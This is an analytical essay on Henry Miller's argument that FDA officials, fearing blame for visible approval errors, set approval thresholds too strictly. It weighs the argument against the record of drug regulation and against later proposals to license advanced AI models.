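# Henry Miller's argument that regulators err toward caution, and its use against licensing AI

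## Miller's argument about the two errors a regulator can make

Henry I. Miller is an American physician and molecular biologist who worked from 1979 to 1994 at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that decides which medicines may go on sale. He argues that such agencies are too cautious. Officials who approve a harmful product can expect hearings and bad press, but they usually face no consequences for holding back a good one. In his view, they therefore ask for more proof of safety than the public interest warrants. Economists made much the same argument about drugs before Miller did, and since 2023 opponents of government licensing for advanced AI models have applied it to AI, mostly without naming him.

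Miller started at the FDA as a medical reviewer of the first genetically engineered drugs, including human insulin and human growth hormone, according to *From the Desk of Thom Golab*, a profile by the president of the American Council on Science and Health, a science advocacy group. He later became a special assistant to the FDA commissioner and the founding director of the agency's Office of Biotechnology. From 1994 to 2018 he was at the Hoover Institution, a public policy think tank at Stanford University. He joined the council's writing staff at the start of 2023. His author page at Science-Based Medicine, *All posts by Henry Miller*, has entries up to May 2026 and gives his affiliation as the Science Literacy Project.

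In August 2017 the New York Times reported that the agricultural company Monsanto had drafted an article that Miller published under his own name on the Forbes website in 2015. Monsanto had asked him to rebut the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which had classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans, and Miller had said he was willing if he could start from "a high-quality draft". Forbes took down his blog and ended its relationship with him. The episode affects Miller's credibility on any story for which he is the only source, but readers can check the logic of his argument about incentives without trusting him.

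### Approval regulation and its two errors

Under approval regulation, a firm must test a product, and a regulator uses the results to permit or forbid the next step, such as sale. In *The Danger of Too Much Caution*, a column for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, Miller recounts how Congress built the American system for drugs in two stages. In 1938, after a medicine containing the poisonous solvent diethylene glycol killed more than a hundred people, Congress required firms to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. A firm could then sell the drug unless the FDA objected. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress amended the law to also require proof that a drug works and to give the FDA control over testing in humans.

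Alexander Schmidt, then FDA commissioner, described how this worked to two Senate subcommittees in August 1974 (U.S. Senate, *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74*, 1974). A firm first tests the drug in animals and sends the agency the results with a plan for human trials. The agency has 30 days to review the plan for safety. The firm then runs its trials and files a new drug application, which the agency approves only if adequate and well-controlled studies show that the drug is safe and effective for the uses on its label. Cohrssen and Miller (2016), in *The FDA's Dr. Nos*, call officials with this power "gatekeeper" regulators. Unlike an ordinary inspector, who must act to take a product off the market, a gatekeeper can keep one off by doing nothing.

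In Miller's usage, a Type I error is approving a product that turns out to be harmful, and a Type II error is rejecting or delaying a product that would have done good. In a 2000 article for the Hoover Institution, his Type II errors also include useful drugs that never reach approval and useful drugs that regulators wrongly withdraw.

Some writers use the labels the other way round. In statistics, where the terms come from, a Type I error means rejecting a starting hypothesis that is true. Miller's usage fits a regulator who starts from the hypothesis that a drug is unsafe or useless. If the regulator instead starts from the hypothesis that the drug is safe and effective, the labels are reversed. The economist Walter Williams (2018) uses them this way in *The Food and Drug Administration's Invisible Victims*, though he makes the same argument as Miller. Even in Cohrssen and Miller's article,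 the summary line under the title criticizes the agency's "fear of Type II errors", while the main text criticizes its aversion to Type I errors.

### The four premises

Miller sets out the argument in the Hoover article and in a short book of the same year, *To America's Health: A Proposal to Reform the Food and Drug Administration*. He does not number his steps, but they come to four:

1. Type I errors are far more visible than Type II errors.
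2. Officials respond to blame, and blame follows visible errors.
3. Nothing else in the system offsets this pressure.
4. The approval threshold, meaning the highest probability of harm at which a regulator will still approve a product, therefore ends up stricter than the public interest warrants.

*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, an essay that quotes Miller's book at length, illustrates the difference in visibility by imagining a boy who dies from a drug's side effects. Reporters interview his parents, and blame falls on the company and the officials who approved the drug. If the same boy dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, neither his parents nor his doctor are likely to know that the drug exists. The manufacturer does know, but Miller says in the Competitive Enterprise Institute column that companies are reluctant to complain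 because the agency has so much discretion over whether they can test and sell products. Cohrssen and Miller add that companies do not want to alarm investors. The essay also argues that, apart from any effect on careers, the mistake of keeping a good drug off the market can last for years because it produces no signal like the injuries, complaints and lawsuits that tend to get a bad drug removed.

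Miller bases his account of how officials respond on an observation he credits to the economist Milton Friedman, that people and organizations usually act in their own interest. For a regulator, this means staying out of trouble. His example is the death of a patient in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. The FDA stopped that trial and all the university's other gene therapy studies. Before anyone had identified the cause of the death, it also halted similar studies elsewhere, including two by Schering-Plough in patients with cancer. Miller regards this as a Type II error provoked by a visible harm. A more cautious reader could disagree, since an unexplained death is also a reason to pause similar experiments until the cause is known. Miller does not present the officials as villains, and cites Donald Kennedy, a former FDA commissioner, for the view that individuals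 are not wholly to blame for conforming to such a system.

The claim that nothing offsets the pressure is the easiest of the four to dispute. Miller considers some possible offsets. He thinks job security, which is supposed to free civil servants to think only of the public, protects the incompetent and still leaves careers open to damage. Congress could investigate delays but rarely does. Miller grants an exception for AIDS activists, who forced the FDA to speed up, but he sees it as a further distortion, because drugs for patients with less organized advocates may then get less attention. When it announced the book, the Hoover Institution described the missing offset as the lack of any constituency that demands improvement. Cohrssen and Miller later gave another exception. Richard Pazdur, head of the FDA's cancer drugs group, had a reputation for obstruction until his wife developed ovarian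 cancer in 2012, after which approval times for cancer drugs fell.

Regulators also face pressure to approve, which Miller's early account largely leaves out. In 1974, the day before Schmidt testified at U.S. Senate hearings, eleven current and former FDA employees appeared under subpoena. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the hearings, said they described harassment and altered memoranda resulting from drug company pressure. Schmidt disputed some of the particulars and promised to investigate others. Miller made a similar complaint in December 2025 in *The FDA's 'fool's gold' standard*, for the Washington Examiner. He attacked a voucher program that promised selected companies a review in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. He wrote that the White House was involved in the selection, and that the agency granted one voucher for a gene therapy two weeks after its leaders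 had overruled career scientists' safety concerns. "Speed alone does not save lives," he concluded. Whether anything offsets the fear of Type I errors therefore depends on the agency and the year.

Miller's conclusion that the threshold is *too* strict also depends on a value judgment that a death from delay counts as much as a death from a side effect. He states this openly in the Competitive Enterprise Institute column, where he says that patients are "just as dead" either way. Someone who thinks the state has a special duty not to license harm could accept everything he says about incentives and still think the resulting caution is about right.

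### Insulin and swine flu

Miller relies mainly on two cases. In the early 1980s he led the FDA team reviewing recombinant human insulin, the first drug made by gene splicing. The team was ready to recommend approval four months after the application came in, at a time when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor said, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly." Miller later persuaded the supervisor's boss to sign while the supervisor was on vacation.

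The story is good evidence of a motive if it is accurate, but it rests on Miller's account, and he does not name the supervisor. The story is much weaker evidence of harm, because the FDA still approved the insulin quickly, in October 1982. The official who signed the approval did so despite working in the same agency under the same incentives. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* presents the anecdote as representative of the agency, but a single case cannot show how often supervisors behaved this way or how often others overruled them.

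His other case is the swine flu vaccine that the FDA approved in 1976. The vaccine worked, but the epidemic never arrived, and some recipients developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a usually temporary paralysis. Miller reports 532 cases, including 32 deaths. By his account, the press and Congress then turned on both the manufacturers and the regulators. In a commentary carried by the Pacific Research Institute, Miller and Jeff Stier conclude that regulators remember such events and respond by delaying later products.

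Miller calls the approval a classic Type I error and adds, in the Hoover Institution article, that a perceived Type I error is "much the same thing". That is true for a theory of blame, since officials fear the reaction whether or not they deserve it, but not for judging the decision. Nobody knew of the side effect when the FDA approved the vaccine, and an approval can be reasonable on the evidence available at the time and still end badly. The case also supports Miller's claim about visibility better than his claim about careers. He writes that an official's career "might be damaged irreparably" by such an approval, but in these accounts he names no FDA official to whom this happened.

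### A formula for the approval threshold

Miller offers no mathematical model, but a simple one makes the fourth premise exact. Suppose a product has probability p of being harmful, and that it does harm worth H if it is harmful and good worth B if it is not. Suppose also that the official feels, as blame, only a share b of the benefit lost when a good product stays off the market and only a share h of the harm done when a bad one gets on.

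Approving carries an expected blame of p × hH. Refusing carries an expected blame of (1 − p) × bB. An official who wants to minimize blame approves when the first number is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

p < bB / (bB + hH).

Suppose B = 100 and H = 400. If the official feels both losses in full (b = h = 1), the threshold is 100/500, or 20%. This is also the right threshold for the public, if B and H count everything the public cares about. If the official feels only a tenth of the lost benefit (b = 0.1 and h = 1), the threshold falls to 10/410, or about 2.4%. The official then rejects a product with a 10% chance of being harmful, although approving it would bring an expected gain of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50.

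Regulators can usually ask for more studies instead of giving an immediate yes or no. In the model, the official with the 2.4% threshold keeps asking until the estimated probability of harm has dropped from 10% to below 2.4%, while patients wait. This is why Miller complains more about delay and cost than about outright refusals. Miller and Stier call the two errors opposite sides of the same coin. That is true for a fixed body of evidence, because a stricter threshold prevents some Type I errors only by causing more Type II errors. But faster or better testing can reduce one without increasing the other.

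Strictness alone does not show that a regulator is biased. If both blame weights are set back to 1 and H is raised from 400 to 4,000, the threshold is again 2.4%. An outsider who sees only that a regulator refuses anything above that level cannot tell whether the regulator fears blame or sincerely believes the possible harm is ten times greater. To show bias, a critic needs independent estimates of B and H, or direct evidence of motive, such as the insulin story is meant to provide.

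### Schmidt and Friedman

The best-known statement of the asymmetry before Miller's is a remark by Alexander Schmidt. As Miller quotes it in the Competitive Enterprise Institute column, Schmidt said the FDA could not find "a single instance" of a congressional committee investigating its failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing approvals were too many to count. Williams dates the remark to 1974 and words it a little differently. Neither writer says where Schmidt made it. The complaint fits his tenure, which ended in November 1976, since the FDA's biography, *Alexander Schmidt*, describes frequent congressional hearings into the agency's operations and policies.

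The U.S. Senate record of August 1974 gives a fuller picture of what Schmidt thought. Senator Kennedy opened the hearings by acknowledging both critics who said the FDA's "go slow policies" kept treatments from Americans and critics who said the agency was lax. Schmidt began his testimony by saying that the two groups were talking about the same drugs. Within a few weeks, he said, a cardiologist had attacked the agency for keeping drugs including propranolol, a heart medicine, off the market, and witnesses had accused it of letting through dangerous drugs, also including propranolol. Kennedy answered that he had heard no witness make that accusation, but he made his own charge that the FDA "always comes down in favor of industry."

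In his written statement Schmidt said that in difficult cases "we will knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety." Schmidt, the head of the agency, thus confirmed the leaning that Miller describes, but he was defending it as a policy. He thought the law struck a proper balance between protecting patients and encouraging new drugs. He conceded that delaying a useful drug harms society without a matching benefit, and he wanted to shorten reviews by planning trials better. Officials may therefore lean toward safety because they believe Congress and the public have asked them to. Miller instead attributes the leaning to officials' fear for their careers, and the two explanations call for different remedies.

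Friedman made the argument about careers directly in an interview that Econlib excerpts, where he asks the listener to imagine being an FDA employee. Nobody will ever know about the millions of lives a rejected drug might have saved, but an employee who approves a drug that turns out like thalidomide faces reproach and the loss of their job. Friedman had criticized the agency since at least 8 January 1973, when his column "Frustrating Drug Advancement" appeared in Newsweek. Reason's *Trends* (1973) lists the column as a source alongside an early study by the economist Sam Peltzman of the costs of the 1962 amendments. Miller added testimony from inside the agency and a plan for changing it.

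### Competing certifiers

Miller's plan in the Hoover Institution article keeps the FDA's final sign-off and the legal requirement that firms demonstrate safety and effectiveness before sale. But the FDA would become mainly "a certifier of certifiers". Private organizations certified by the FDA, which Miller calls drug certifying bodies, would oversee clinical trials and do the first review of each application. Manufacturers would choose among these bodies and pay them by contract. Certified foreign regulators could compete with them by sending approved applications straight to the FDA.

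Competition is supposed to correct the incentives. A certifier that delays a good application loses customers, so it bears some of the loss from a Type II error, which raises b in the model. But because firms pay certifiers and can replace them, certifiers also have a reason to be lenient. Miller's safeguards against this are the certification itself and the final decision, both of which stay with the FDA. The official making that decision would still take the blame if an approved drug did harm, and a nervous supervisor could hold up a certifier's recommendation just as one held up the insulin team's. The plan would shorten the work before the final decision but leave the official's incentives largely unchanged.

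Miller addresses that remaining problem in the Competitive Enterprise Institute column, which he wrote after Merck had withdrawn its painkiller Vioxx. He proposes an independent ombudsman with its own scientific and legal experts and the power to punish FDA employees for severe, avoidable errors of either kind, including unjustified delay.

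## Whether the record of drug approval supports the argument

Miller makes three claims that need different evidence: that officials face more blame for Type I errors than for Type II errors, that fear of blame changes their decisions, and that those decisions are more cautious than patients' interests warrant. Evidence for one does not establish the others, because officials can fear blame and still decide well, and an agency can be too strict for reasons unrelated to blame.

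### Blame for approvals and blame for delay

Most of the evidence that Congress and the press punish Type I errors more heavily is testimony, such as Schmidt's remark about committee hearings. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* describes reviewers' dread of hearings and television exposés, but it counts neither hearings nor news stories. Congress has also heard complaints about delay. In June 1979 the physician William Wardell submitted a statement to House hearings on drug approval that blamed delay for thousands of deaths a year. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting's 2007 study of FDA decisions, cites it. Miller himself wrote in 2000 that more than a hundred studies and inquiries had documented the harm the approval system does, but that the reports "just seem to get filed away and forgotten." Delay has thus received attention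 from experts and sometimes from Congress, so Miller's claim is more defensible if it is narrowed to the claim that officials are rarely punished for delay.

The victims of a Type I error can be hard to identify too. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after a trial in which patients taking it had heart attacks and strokes at twice the rate of the control group. An FDA epidemiologist, David Graham, estimated that the use of Vioxx instead of similar painkillers had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003. Heart attacks are so common that nobody could say which of these people would have lived without the drug, so their number had to be estimated statistically, as it would be for deaths from delay. Miller's contrast between visible and invisible victims fits best when a side effect is rare and distinctive, like the birth defects that thalidomide caused.

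Patients who organize can also make Type II errors visible. Miller grants this for AIDS, and activists' pressure there both sped up reviews and changed the kind of evidence the FDA would accept. Carpenter and Ting report that, partly in response to demand for HIV treatments, new rules in 1992 and 1997 let firms use surrogate markers to show that a drug works. These markers are measurements that stand in for outcomes such as survival, and they are less conclusive.

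### The rejections of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the FDA rejected RP1, a melanoma treatment from the biotech company Replimune. Twenty-two researchers who had worked on its trials then wrote an open letter urging the agency to reconsider, according to BioSpace's *Replimune's advanced melanoma drug rebuffed by FDA for second time*. The main trial had no comparison group. Fierce Pharma's *Replimune secures FDA approval for melanoma therapy Tudriqev after long regulatory battle* explains that patients received RP1 together with Opdivo, an existing cancer drug, and FDA reviewers objected that they could not isolate RP1's effect. The agency rejected the drug again in April 2026. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board used the case to attack Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner.

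Replimune spoke out, although Miller says companies usually keep quiet. Pharmaphorum's *FDA hands another rejection to Replimune's melanoma therapy* quotes its chief executive, Sushil Patel, as saying that patients would go without the treatment "Not because the medicine failed. Because the system did." But Replimune had already warned that it could not continue developing RP1 without approval, so it had little to lose by offending the agency. A large firm with many other applications under review might still keep quiet.

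By early June the FDA had reopened the application. An advisory panel voted 10 to 3 in the drug's favor, and in August the agency approved it under the name Tudriqev. The evidence was a response rate of 24.2% among 91 patients, with half of the responses lasting at least 14.1 months, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Replimune Wins FDA Approval for Tudriqev After Regulatory Setbacks*. Miller's supporters can call this a Type II error that the agency eventually corrected, while a skeptic can say that public pressure led the agency to approve the drug on weak evidence. The trial had no comparison group, so its results can't show which of them is right.

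In his two main cases, Miller names no official who lost a job over an approval. Vinay Prasad, who ran the FDA's vaccine and biotech division, lost his job over rejections. Perrone and Kim (2026), in *Marty Makary resigns as Trump's FDA chief*, report that Prasad had to leave twice in less than a year because he had antagonized specialty drugmakers and groups for patients with rare diseases. But he was a senior deputy handpicked by Makary, so his experience may be a poor guide to the risks an ordinary reviewer faces.

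The outcry played a smaller part in Makary's own resignation on 12 May 2026. Perrone and Kim write that he seemed likely to survive it, despite a campaign urging President Trump to fire him. Then anti-abortion groups accused him of stalling a review of the abortion pill mifepristone, and vaping executives told Trump that he was blocking their products. The week before he left, the FDA authorized the first fruit-flavored e-cigarettes. According to The Week's *FDA head Marty Makary resigns under pressure*, his confidants said that he ultimately left over that decision, which he opposed. Axios' *Marty Makary out as FDA chief* (2026) lists the rare-disease rejections among the controversies of his tenure. The rejections probably weakened him, but the later disputes seem to have led to his resignation. In the vaping dispute, too, an official was attacked for withholding approval, although the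 attack came from an industry with access to the president, not from patients.

The agency changed course quickly. BioCentury's *FDA reviving drugs derailed under Makary and Prasad* (2026) counted at least seven therapies that the FDA had approved, revived or reopened between March and the start of June. Jensen's *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (2026) reported that in October the FDA announced a plan to review rare-disease drugs more flexibly.

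Fear of blame is a poor explanation for the rejections themselves. Prasad and Makary stood by the decisions while patients, doctors, companies and newspapers blamed them, and drugmakers said FDA staff had earlier given some of the drugs the go-ahead. Officials who cared mainly about avoiding criticism would have approved the drugs. Prasad and Makary may have rejected them because they thought the evidence was too weak.

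### User fees and deadlines

Since 1992 the FDA has also been under more regular pressure to decide quickly. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, firms pay a fee with each application. The fees were expected to raise about $300 million over five years and pay for 600 new examiners, according to a news report from the time quoted by Carpenter and Ting. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would review 90% of standard new drugs within 12 months and 90% of priority drugs within six. The target for standard drugs later became ten months. Average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

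Anyone can count missed deadlines, so the law gave officials a reason to avoid delay that Miller's premises leave out. The shorter reviews that followed do not show that fear of blame had caused the earlier delays, because six hundred extra examiners would have shortened reviews even at an agency where nobody worried about blame. The FDA can also meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, and the deadlines start only when a firm applies. Officials who want more evidence can still ask for it before then, during clinical trials, and Carpenter and Ting note that the time firms spent on trials did not fall after 1992.

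Deadlines may lead the FDA to approve some drugs too readily. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems than drugs it gave more time. The FDA disputed the analysis and prepared a rebuttal, according to Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?*. Psychiatric Times reported that Carpenter and his coauthors recommended relying more on staffing and less on deadlines, which they thought would keep reviews efficient without the added risk.

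If the finding is right and the deadline is the cause, the pressure to decide on time is strong enough to produce Type I errors. But difficult applications probably take longest to review, and those drugs might have caused more trouble no matter when the FDA approved them. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* gives a more favorable account of the 1990s reforms, in which more drugs left the market only because more had entered it, and the rate of withdrawal did not rise. Both findings could be true, since approvals made just before a deadline could be riskier than others while the overall rate stayed flat.

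Slow reviews had not kept unexpected risks off the market either. Carpenter and Ting use a U.S. General Accounting Office sample of 196 drugs that the FDA approved between 1976 and 1985, before it had review deadlines. Half of them later needed serious label changes. A new warning does not prove that an approval was a mistake, because a drug can be worth having despite a risk that nobody knew about when it was approved. Withdrawal is a stronger sign of a mistake, and of 1,071 drugs that the FDA approved from 1984 onward, 6.1% later left the market in at least one other highly developed country. About 2.9% never entered five or more such markets, which may mean that regulators there were warier than the FDA. Carpenter and Ting also observe that the United States eventually approves most drugs that other countries approve, so the complaint against the FDA is mainly about delay.

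### Firms choose what the regulator sees

Error rates are a poor measure of a regulator's caution, because firms decide which products to test and submit. Carpenter and Ting had reliable data on the clinical development of 16,723 drugs. Firms had submitted 2,789 of these to the FDA, or about one in six, and had abandoned the others or left them in development.

In Carpenter and Ting's model, a firm knows more than the regulator about how good its product is likely to be. The firm can run up to two tests, whose results everyone sees, and before or after each test it can submit the product or give up. Tests and submissions cost money. The regulator approves a product if its expected quality is above a fixed standard, which is higher than the firm would choose.

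Suppose a regulator's standard for approval is an expected quality of 0.41. A promising product has an expected quality of 0.40 before any test and 0.50 after one success. A weak product starts at 0.20 and rises to 0.33 after one success and 0.43 after two. If the regulator knew which products were promising, it would approve those after one success and the weak ones only after two. But it sees only that an application has one success. If a quarter of products are promising and every firm with one success applies, the average quality of the applications is 0.40, just below the standard. Approving them all would let in too many weak products, but rejecting them all would keep out the promising ones.

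In one equilibrium of the model, the regulator approves some of these applications and rejects others, at a rate that leaves firms with weak products no better off applying early than testing again. The regulator then makes both types of error even though its standard does not change.

The error rates also depend on the cost of testing. When further testing is cheap, a firm with a weak product has less reason to gamble on applying early. The regulator can then approve more early applications, so Type I errors rise and Type II errors fall. After long development the relationship reverses, because a firm that has kept paying for expensive tests has shown some confidence in its product. In the model, a higher approval standard still means fewer Type I errors and more Type II errors. But a critic who compares raw error rates between two periods or two groups of firms may be measuring the firms'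 costs instead of the regulator's caution.

Carpenter and Ting checked their predictions against the FDA's record, using a firm's experience as a sign of low testing costs. Among large firms whose drugs had spent more than ten years in development, more experienced firms had markedly fewer drugs withdrawn abroad, as the model predicts. The model predicts the opposite pattern for short development, but this was clear in only one sample, of 18 drugs. Carpenter and Ting tested only Type I errors, not the Type II errors that concern Miller, because drugs that the FDA permanently rejects but other countries use successfully are too rare to analyze.

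### Estimates of deaths from delay

The best-known estimate concerns beta-blockers, drugs that reduce the workload of the heart. Wardell estimated that the late arrival of one of them, alprenolol, led to more than 10,000 American deaths a year. In principle, such a figure is the number of people who would have taken the drug, multiplied by the share of them whose deaths it would have prevented. To attribute the deaths to the regulator, one must also know when the firm would have applied and how long a reasonable review would have taken. Carpenter and Ting call Wardell's claim plausible but say that he made it without a rigorous statistical method, and they knew of no later study that had confirmed or refuted it. Hilts estimated fewer deaths and put less of the blame on the FDA, though Carpenter and Ting find his account thin as well. Graham's estimate for Vioxx is roughly 5,000 to 11,000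 deaths a year over five years, so figures of this quality do not show which type of error kills more people.

Estimates of the lives a drug could save are easily inflated. Ross Marchand's opinion article *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (Washington Examiner, 2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal columnist's statement that Replimune's treatment "could save 2,500 lives each year." Patel put annual deaths from advanced melanoma in the United States at about 8,500, so the drug would have to prevent nearly three in ten of them. The trial measured response to treatment, not deaths prevented, and about a quarter of the patients assessed responded.

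### Whether the statistical standard is too strict

The usual statistical standard for drug trials allows a useless drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) ask which percentage would minimize the expected harm to patients, an approach that avoids counting past victims. They define a Type I error more narrowly than Miller does, as approving a drug that does not work and has side effects.

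The model measures harm on a scale where 1 is death. For each disease, it adds the number of deaths to the years people lived with disability, weighted by severity, and divides by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. With American data for 2010, this gives 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. That is the loss per patient when the FDA rejects a drug that works. The same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment gives 0.07, which is the loss per patient when the FDA approves a useless drug. The model also counts harm from the trial, because participants may take a useless drug and everyone else waits longer for a good one. It starts from a 50% chance that the drug works.

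These losses can go straight into the formula for the approval threshold. For pancreatic cancer, the regulator should approve if the probability that the drug is useless, given the trial results, is below 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), or 91%. For prostate cancer the figure is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.07), or 42%. Montazerhodjat and Lo then find the trial size and statistical standard that together minimize expected harm. Some of their results are:

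| Disease | Severity | Best standard | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.86% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.64% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.56% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.05% | 1,845 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.25% | 2,028 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.32% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.22% | 2,414 |

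Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat found that the usual 2.5% significance threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases they studied and too lenient for the other five: diabetes, prostate cancer, breast cancer, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The published version of their paper, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), gives optimal thresholds of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

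The finding that the standard is too lenient depends on the larger trials. In a conventional trial, which has 1,345 patients in each half and a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works, a 2.5% standard would be right only for a disease with a severity of about 0.02, milder than any of the 25. For prostate cancer, the best standard in a trial of that size is about 4%. This supports Miller's claim that the bar is too high. But for 22 of the 25 diseases the best trial is larger than the conventional one, and larger trials take longer, so the analysis does not support a general demand for less testing.

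The results also depend heavily on the inputs. If a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60% chance of working before the trial instead of 50%, the best standard loosens from 27.9% to 51.2%, and a less promising drug would need a stricter one. The side-effect figure is 0.07 for every drug, although some are far more toxic than others.

In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an essay for the Foundation for Economic Education, the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that the analysis understates the harm of caution because it takes the supply of new drugs as given, when expensive trials discourage firms from developing them. The omission is real, and correcting it would strengthen the case for a looser standard or smaller trials. Tabarrok also points out that people tend to discover mistaken approvals but not mistaken rejections. The FDA's reversals in 2026 are exceptions, and the eventual American approval of most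 foreign drugs suggests that wrongly delayed products often get through, though patients may have died in the meantime.

Even if the standard is too strict, fear of blame may not be the reason. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that trial designers took the 2.5% convention from other industries, mainly manufacturing. The two also found no sign that the FDA's faster review programs relax it for deadlier diseases. An agency that followed the convention out of habit would be too strict about pancreatic cancer even if none of its officials feared for their careers. To tell habit from fear, one would need to know whether reviewers become stricter after a hearing about a harmful drug, or more lenient after a campaign by patients.

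## How the argument is used against licensing AI

On 16 May 2023, a Senate subcommittee heard two proposals to license AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wanted a new agency to license the most powerful models. A senator suggested modeling it on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, and Altman called that a "great analogy". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, wanted an agency like the FDA to weigh a system's risks against its benefits before a company could deploy it widely.

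The journalist Ronald Bailey replied the same day, in Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that the FDA's delays cause more deaths than approving drugs quickly and withdrawing the bad ones later would. He gave no figures, and the existing estimates are too rough to show whether he is right. He also blamed the FDA for the 12 to 15 years that a new drug takes to get from the laboratory to patients, although some of that time goes to research that firms would have to do under any rules.

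Bailey pointed to two agencies that he thought had done badly and predicted that a third would do the same, but he did not discuss what officials fear. A supporter of licensing can answer that Congress could design the new agency better. Miller's argument, if it is sound, weakens that answer, because any official who must approve products before sale is blamed more for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one.

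Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two technology policy analysts, did not use the asymmetry argument in their 2023 reply for the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organization. They argued that an AI agency would have no field of expertise of its own, because AI is useful in every industry and the people who know how to judge its use in transport or medicine already work at existing agencies. They also expected regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it regulates. Leading AI companies that helped to shape the first rules could use them to raise their rivals' costs. Thierer and Chilson did worry about delay, though they did not trace it to officials' fear of blame. Companies update AI systems weekly or even daily, they argued, so many audits would be obsolete before auditors finished them.

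Capture and fear of blame would lead an agency to make different mistakes. A captured agency would readily approve the leading companies' models and delay their rivals', while a fearful one would be slow to approve anyone's. Marcus himself had warned the senators about capture, so he and his critics partly agreed about that danger.

### The case for licensing

Supporters developed the proposal over the following months. For *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 20 experts about applying the FDA's methods to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The institute concluded that these models may pose risks "similar to – or even greater than" those of the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices. The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies the social effects of AI, called approval before sale "potentially the most powerful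 stage of regulatory intervention".

The AI Now Institute also valued the FDA for making firms produce information, which it considered urgent for AI because so little was known about how companies develop and deploy it. It held that a regulator has to ask whether an AI system's benefits outweigh its harms, and that there was no clear evidence of the specific benefits. This challenges the objection about delay, because a critic who says that licensing would hold back valuable systems needs some estimate of their value, and mandatory testing is one way to get it.

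Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, gives a fuller case for licensing in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. She compares AI companies to drug companies before the FDA. A drug company that paid for careful testing was then at a disadvantage against companies that did not, so all of them had reason to skip it. Mandatory testing removed that disadvantage. She writes that the burden of proving an AI system safe "must be on the developer", and that waiting until after release is risky because a dangerous system may be impossible to withdraw: "how do you recall bytes when something goes wrong?"

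Javorsky accepts much of what Miller says about officials. She writes that "federal regulators themselves are not incentivized to take risks" and that they want to avoid the political fallout from a bad drug. She considers their falling tolerance for risk a key reason why drug development has become more expensive and less innovative. She still wants an FDA for AI, partly because of what happened with nuclear power. In her account, governments placed no limits on the technology at first, then regulated even its peaceful use too strictly after accidents such as Chernobyl. Bailey also thinks regulators stifled nuclear power, but he concludes that Congress should not create another such agency, whereas Javorsky wants Congress to create one before an accident. If she is right, early licensing could prevent some Type II errors by preventing the disaster that would make regulators overreact.

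Of two cases Javorsky takes from the FDA's history, one fits Miller's account of officials' incentives and the other does not. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer in her first month at the agency, refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was inadequate. The company pressed her in dozens of visits, and colleagues criticized her. After the drug was found to have caused birth defects in Europe, President Kennedy gave her an award. Javorsky presents this as a success for approval regulation, and it was, but rewarding an official for a refusal also fits Miller's account. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although none of the eleven voting members of its advisory committee had said that the key study supported its effectiveness. If Miller is right, fear of blame should have prevented that approval. A congressional investigation found that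 the agency had worked too closely with the manufacturer, Biogen. Javorsky therefore wants an AI regulator independent of the industry and able to adapt quickly when its rules do harm.

Some people who take the proposal seriously do not want a copy of the FDA. Daniel Carpenter, who studied the agency's errors with Ting, warns with Ezell in *An FDA for AI* that approval regulation would be a poor fit for frontier models if governments applied it simplistically.

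### Hassett's remark and the replies to it

In 2026 the Trump administration revived the idea, although it had promised to remove obstacles to AI. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and gave access only to selected partners. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order under which new models would reach the public only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". According to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), the order was meant to protect business and government networks from cyberattacks. Hassett was speaking only of models that might create security vulnerabilities, not all AI products.

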